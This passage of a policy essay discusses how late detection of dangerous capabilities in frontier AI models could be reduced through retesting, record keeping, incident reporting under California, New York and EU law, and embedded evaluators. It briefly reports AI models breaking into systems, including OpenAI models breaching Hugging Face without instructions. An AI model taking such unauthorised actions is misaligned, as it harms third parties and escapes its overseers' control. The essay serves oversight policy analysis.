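Developers should keep testing models after release because better tools can make an old model more dangerous. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and automatically withdraw the finding when an assumption stops being true. New releases and serious incidents would prompt extra reviews, and software would continuously monitor whatever changes fastest.

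For a capability test, the assumptions would include the scaffold, the token budget and the best known elicitation method. When a new scaffold improves a result, the developer should rerun its older models with that scaffold. It should also retest them when another company's model unexpectedly succeeds at a task. For example, after GPT-6 Astra broke an Enigma message, a user took only five days to show that Claude Opus 5 could help break another.

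Retesting mainly shortens delays caused by poor elicitation and infrequent tests. It is also fairly cheap. AISI's main cybersecurity tasks cost about $3,500 per model to run, so a developer with ten models on sale could repeat them every month for about $420,000 a year. Laboratory trials with volunteers cost far more and could not run monthly. Retesting covers only abilities that somebody has thought to test, so it would have revealed the skill at ciphers only if the developer had included a cipher test.

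### Records that allow a later check

Once a developer recognizes a crossing, it needs to know who has already used the ability. Heron's developer would want to search two months of conversations for people who had asked about biological weapons. With good records, it could identify suspicious accounts, warn the authorities and estimate when the model first showed the ability. Anthropic found its models' earlier break-ins by reviewing records it already had.

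How long a developer should keep the records depends on how late it expects to notice a crossing. With quarterly tests that each have a 60 percent chance of detection, half of all crossings take more than three months to notice. A developer that deletes its records after three months would lose the earliest evidence in those cases. Covering nine crossings in ten would require keeping records for about eight and a half months. Longer retention also gives people more opportunity to steal or misuse the private conversations in the records. A developer could keep full records only for requests that its filters flag, but the filters may miss requests that use an ability nobody has recognized yet.

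European law requires developers of the largest models to keep up-to-date documentation of their training, testing and results, and to give it to regulators on request. Regulators can use it to check whether a developer overlooked a warning sign, but the requirement does not cover customers' conversations.

### Reporting incidents

A company that discloses an incident can help others recognize the same danger in their own models, as OpenAI did for Anthropic with the Hugging Face breach. Incident reporting laws are supposed to make this more reliable.

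California's Senate Bill 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act gives them 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). European law requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A New York report must include the date and a short description of the event, explain why it qualifies, and state whether it involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can also file reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, so a user who witnesses an incident doesn't have to rely on the developer to report it.

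These laws shorten the last delay, which is the time a developer takes to tell others. The 12-day difference between California and New York could matter during an attack, but it is small compared with a detection lag of several months. A developer also cannot report something it hasn't noticed. The version of the RAISE Act signed in December 2025 partly addressed this by starting the reporting period once a developer had learned enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident had occurred, JD Supra reports, so a company could not wait for certainty.

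A model can also cross a threshold without causing any incident. If nobody had misused Heron during the 61 days it was unprotected, there might have been nothing to report. California's regular summaries of risk from internal use could still reveal such a case, but only if the developer had assessed the risk correctly.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators who work inside a company can shorten the delays in judging results and reporting them. They can read the same test results as employees and object when a committee asks for another study. Amodei proposes a law requiring companies to give such evaluators roughly the access employees have, and writes that Anthropic has begun working with some. Brundage and colleagues would extend outside auditors' access to model internals, computing budgets, records of decisions and interviews with staff. They would also have auditors examine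 models that a company uses only internally, which the public otherwise learns about months later.

But resident evaluators cannot see an ability that nobody has drawn out of the model, and they may adopt the company's assumptions after a long time there. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period for people moving between auditing a company and working for it. Evaluators must also be free to publish their findings, and Anthropic's redactions to METR's report show that access alone does not guarantee this.

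Evaluators have little effect if nobody has the power to act on what they find. Amodei would let the government block a release, a training run or internal use when the risk is unacceptable. The government would have to follow a defined administrative process first. Lifland supports that power but expects the judgments to be contested, because the science of risk assessment is still weak. A process that requires firm proof would bring back the delay that evaluators were meant to shorten.

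### Hosted models and published weights

Late recognition does much less harm when the model runs only on the developer's servers. The developer can add a filter for every user at once, close accounts or withdraw the model. *Article 93* of the EU AI Act also lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Withdrawing the model stops further use but doesn't undo earlier harm.

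Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can run and modify their own copies. Deleting the files from its website does not remove those copies, and the developer cannot add a filter to them or see what people do with them. The same is true if someone steals the weights. Staged access, retesting and kept records lose most of their value once copies are circulating, so the checks have to come before publication. A developer could first offer the model on its own servers for some months, then publish the weights only if neither testers nor users find anything dangerous. European law exempts many open models from some documentation duties, but it does not exempt open models with systemic risk.

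Even if the leading developers publish nothing, other companies will eventually release open models with similar abilities. In July 2026, Epoch AI reported estimates from AISI and the security firm Irregular that GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, had cybersecurity skills between those of Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four to seven months earlier. In November, Amodei wrote that leading US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

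The time left for defensive work, such as repairing vulnerable software or preparing hospitals, is this lead minus the detection lag. The table uses the average lags calculated earlier for monthly and quarterly tests, as well as a lag of 8.4 months, within which quarterly tests detect nine in ten crossings.

| Time until recognition | Left if open models trail by 4 months | By 7 months | By 12 months |
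|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 months | 2.3 months | 5.3 months | 10.3 months |
| 4 months | None | 3 months | 8 months |
| 8.4 months | None | None | 3.6 months |

With quarterly tests and the July estimate, defenders would have between zero and three months on average. They could repair some urgent software flaws in that time, but could hardly develop and distribute a new vaccine. The table counts both the lead and the detection lag from the model's release. If the model crossed the threshold earlier, while only employees could use it, part of the lag may have passed before release, and defenders would have more time.

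The lead over open models may be unusually long now. Epoch AI cautioned that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol broke with the earlier trend in cybersecurity, so the estimate of four to seven months may not show how soon open models will match them. It also covers only cybersecurity, and open models could trail by more or less in biology.

### The law in December 2026

California's law has been in force since 1 January 2026 (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026), but New York's has not yet taken effect. Both laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

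| Law | Compute trigger | Deadline for incident reports | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Without undue delay | In force, with Commission enforcement since 2 August |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | 15 days | In force since 1 January |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The European Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also fine a company for refusing to provide information. However, its evaluation unit had only 36 staff in late July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A unit that small will probably rely heavily on developers' own tests, and so learn of most crossings only after the developers do.

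New York's attorney general will enforce the RAISE Act, and private citizens cannot sue under it, IRMI explains. A new state office may accept federal rules in place of the state's own incident reporting rules, according to Davis Polk. No federal law yet imposes comparable duties on frontier developers. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025, days before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, the National Law Review reports. Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

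### The case against these rules

Rules that apply before a model has been shown to be dangerous will burden some harmless ones. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act, she objected that it would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature then amended it to follow California's law more closely.

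*Domestic frontier AI regulation* argues that a compute trigger is a light burden because only a few companies can afford a frontier training run, and they do one only once or twice a year. This argument was more convincing in 2025. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported that by April 2026 tens of models were about to pass the European trigger, which dates from 2023, and the Commission had not committed to updating it. The argument is still stronger for California and New York, where the trigger is ten times higher and the heaviest duties fall on developers with large revenues.

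Other critics would regulate what people do with AI, or the harm they cause, instead of the models. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a similar point in 2024 when he vetoed an earlier bill that covered models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in a high-risk setting. This approach has an advantage when a crossing is noticed late, because a law against hacking applies from the first day a model can help with it, even if nobody knows that it can.

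Punishment works best when the police can find the culprit and a court can order compensation for the damage. It would come too late to stop an epidemic, and it may deter nobody if a model acts without instructions, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face. Regulating uses can be burdensome too. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU AI Act's separate duties for high-risk uses demand too much and that the 2026 amendments mostly bought time.

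The objection about burden is stronger against some rules than others. A 90-day wait or a restriction on access delays useful work with every model it covers, including the harmless ones. Repeating automated tests on released models is far less burdensome and hardly affects users, so a developer can justify it even if very few of those models ever become dangerous.
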